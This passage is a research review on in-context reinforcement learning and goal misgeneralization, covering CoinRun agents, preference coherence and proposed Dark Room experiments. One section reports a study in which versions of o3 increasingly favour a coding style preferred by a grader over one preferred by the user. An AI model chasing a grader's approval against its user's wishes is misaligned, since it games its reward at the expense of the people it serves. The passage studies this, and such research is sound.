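*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on programming problems and text-based science tasks, giving them a record of their earlier attempts with a reward attached to each. The models improved about as much with random or missing rewards as with true ones. On the programming problems, they improved only slightly less when the rewards were reversed, so that good attempts had low rewards and bad ones had high rewards. In a further test with a fixed set of attempts in the record, true rewards beat both random and reversed ones in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem.

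That figure probably understates the effect of reward. In 213 of the 360 cases, the record didn't help even with true rewards, and Kwon and colleagues counted ties as showing no sensitivity to reward. A programming problem also states what the program should do, so a model can pursue that goal without any rewards. *PARL* (2025) reports the opposite result for a language model that relied on the record in its prompt. With true rewards, the model beat standard reinforcement learning agents at Blackjack and roughly matched them at crossing a frozen lake, but did worse than all of them at a harder taxi-driving task. With random rewards, it failed to learn effectively in any of the three tasks. Neither study trained its models to adapt across tasks, so both are better evidence about language models than about RL² agents.

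A different experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can make a language model more sensitive to what it believes earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, that preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The experiment measured how much more often the first copy used the style than the second. In versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, this gap tended to grow over training. When neither authority was the grader, the gap stayed small.

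The goal of a model like this changes with its beliefs about reward, as a general learner's would. But Højmark and colleagues put those beliefs into the weights, so the experiment doesn't involve in-context adaptation. Their measure also doesn't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses it to achieve something else.

An agent can also have general skills but a fixed goal. Grigsby and colleagues varied a walker's body during training but never its reward. The walker learned to move many different bodies but did not respond when the reward changed.

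### Running past the coin

This combination can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, agents learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The levels varied, but in training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

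To distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. The first averages the path's probability over agents that pursue various goals, and the second averages it over policies with no assumed goal. They tested this in a small grid, scoring each explanation by negative log probability, where lower means a better fit. One policy walked to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. Its path scored 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so the policy counts as goal-directed. Another policy got stuck when its starting position changed. Its path scored 72 and 69, so it counts as incompetent.

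The CoinRun agent had no memory, so it could not adapt in context, and Langosco and colleagues note that their results don't demonstrate a learned optimizer. The agent may not even have had a single stored objective, because its actions and its reward estimates pointed to different goals. During training, the network also learned to estimate future reward, and these estimates were highest just before the wall at the end of the level. Yet when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

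Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. An agent that ignored the coin would lose up to 10 points in any one of those levels, but at most 0.2 points per level averaged over all the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) builds on this kind of difference between average and worst-case loss. It proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training comes close to maximising average return, but not when it comes close to minimising the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, although they didn't always find the policy that the theory requires.

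*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) shows how coherent an agent's preferences can be outside its training. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Most then trained on a second object. To test the agents, the researchers placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

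They then asked whether a single score for each object could explain the choices, using the rule

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the others. The agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked those features. Brown and Young point out that training did not require the agents to have coherent preferences among unfamiliar objects.

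In its pure form, the task inference account predicts goal misgeneralization when a new setting looks like a training task and the old behaviour is still possible, because an agent that recognises the setting will competently do what used to earn reward. It predicts incompetence when the setting matches no training task or when the old behaviour no longer works, as when new walls block a memorised route. The general learning account predicts that the agent will make mistakes at first and correct them once it sees what earns reward. Goal misgeneralization that persists even though the agent can observe the reward is therefore evidence against general learning about goals, but the agent may still learn generally about other things, as the walker did.

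*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with separate models of how the world changes and what is rewarded. A better model of the world makes the agent less likely to fail through incompetence, but if its model of reward is wrong, better predictions also help it reach the wrong goal. By the same reasoning, training on many environments with one fixed reward could make goal misgeneralization worse.

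### A box, an empty room and a penalised square

A worked example shows how the accounts differ. Suppose an agent has trained in the 9 by 9 Dark Room, where it starts in the centre, has 20 steps and gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends on a hidden goal square. It then enters three new rooms. In the first, stepping onto a certain square opens a box and gives a reward of 1, but the agent has to step off and back on to get the reward again. The second room has no reward. In the third, a square that was often the goal in training gives a reward of −1 for every step the agent spends on it.

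| Room | Task inference | General learning |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Finds the box, then stays on it or looks for a goal elsewhere | Learns to step off and on again |
| No reward | Searches for a goal that isn't there | Searches, then has nothing to learn from |
| Penalised square | Depends on how the network treats a reward it has never seen | Avoids the square, even at some cost |

If the box is four steps from the centre, an agent that walks straight to it and then keeps stepping off and on earns 9 in an episode. An agent that has learned to return to the last reward and stay there earns 1. A Bayesian agent that allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false reading at each step would, after the first reward and with 76 squares still untried, put the odds that the box is the goal at 999 to 76, or about 13 to 1 in favour. One more step on the box without reward would change the odds to 76 to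 1 against, so the agent would treat the reward as a false reading and search elsewhere. A general learner should eventually discover that stepping off the box and returning earns more reward.

No one appears to have published a test of a goal-square agent on anything like the box, though such a test would be close to the change of task that Marks asked for. The nearest case is Grigsby and colleagues' walker, but a Dark Room agent might do better than the walker because it trains with many reward functions and so has to take reward into account.

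In the room without reward, every policy earns zero, so the agent's score can't distinguish between the accounts, but its movements can help. Visiting the other 80 squares takes at least four episodes. After that, the agent has ruled out every training task, and the task inference account no longer predicts what it will do. An agent with a fixed goal of its own, such as reaching a particular corner, would keep pursuing it. In a related test by Brown and Young, agents chose among objects that had never earned them a reward, but those agents weren't trained to adapt in context. No one seems to have systematically recorded where a meta-trained agent goes in a room with no reward.

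*Predictive representations* (2024) reviews a precedent for the penalised square in animal research. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. The rat then gets access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produces food, so the rat can't relearn the value of pressing during the test. If it presses less, it was acting to get the food, whereas pressing as before means it was acting from habit. Rats tend to press less after moderate training but to keep pressing after extensive training.

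Whether a Dark Room agent leaves a square that gives a reward of −1 depends on how its network handles that reward, which no training task gave. The agent leaves if the network treats any reward other than 1 as a sign that the goal is elsewhere, but stays if it treats any reward other than 0 as a sign of the goal. Staying loses 17 points in an episode when the square is four steps away. Leaving is weak evidence of general learning, because the agent may only have inferred that this square isn't the goal.

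A better version would put an ordinary goal directly beyond the penalised square and raise the penalty to 5. The agent would then lose 2 points by taking two extra steps around the square, or 5 by crossing it. A general learner should learn to take the detour, while an agent that only looks for the goal would keep walking straight across.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) come close to this with SafeDarkRoom, a version of the Dark Room with obstacles that the agent must learn to avoid by colliding with them. Both studies train mainly on goals and obstacles near the centre and test on ones near the edges, so the test positions are unusual. But the agents encounter costs throughout training, and these come from obstacles, not from squares that used to be goals. Success would show that an agent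 can infer where obstacles are, which task inference could also explain.

Nobody appears to have published the version with a familiar goal, although it would be simple to run with a decision-pretrained transformer. In Lee and colleagues' offline test, the network reads a fixed dataset and then acts without further feedback, much as the rat does in the final stage. An experimenter could change the reward on one square in the dataset from 1 to −1 and compare the paths the network takes.
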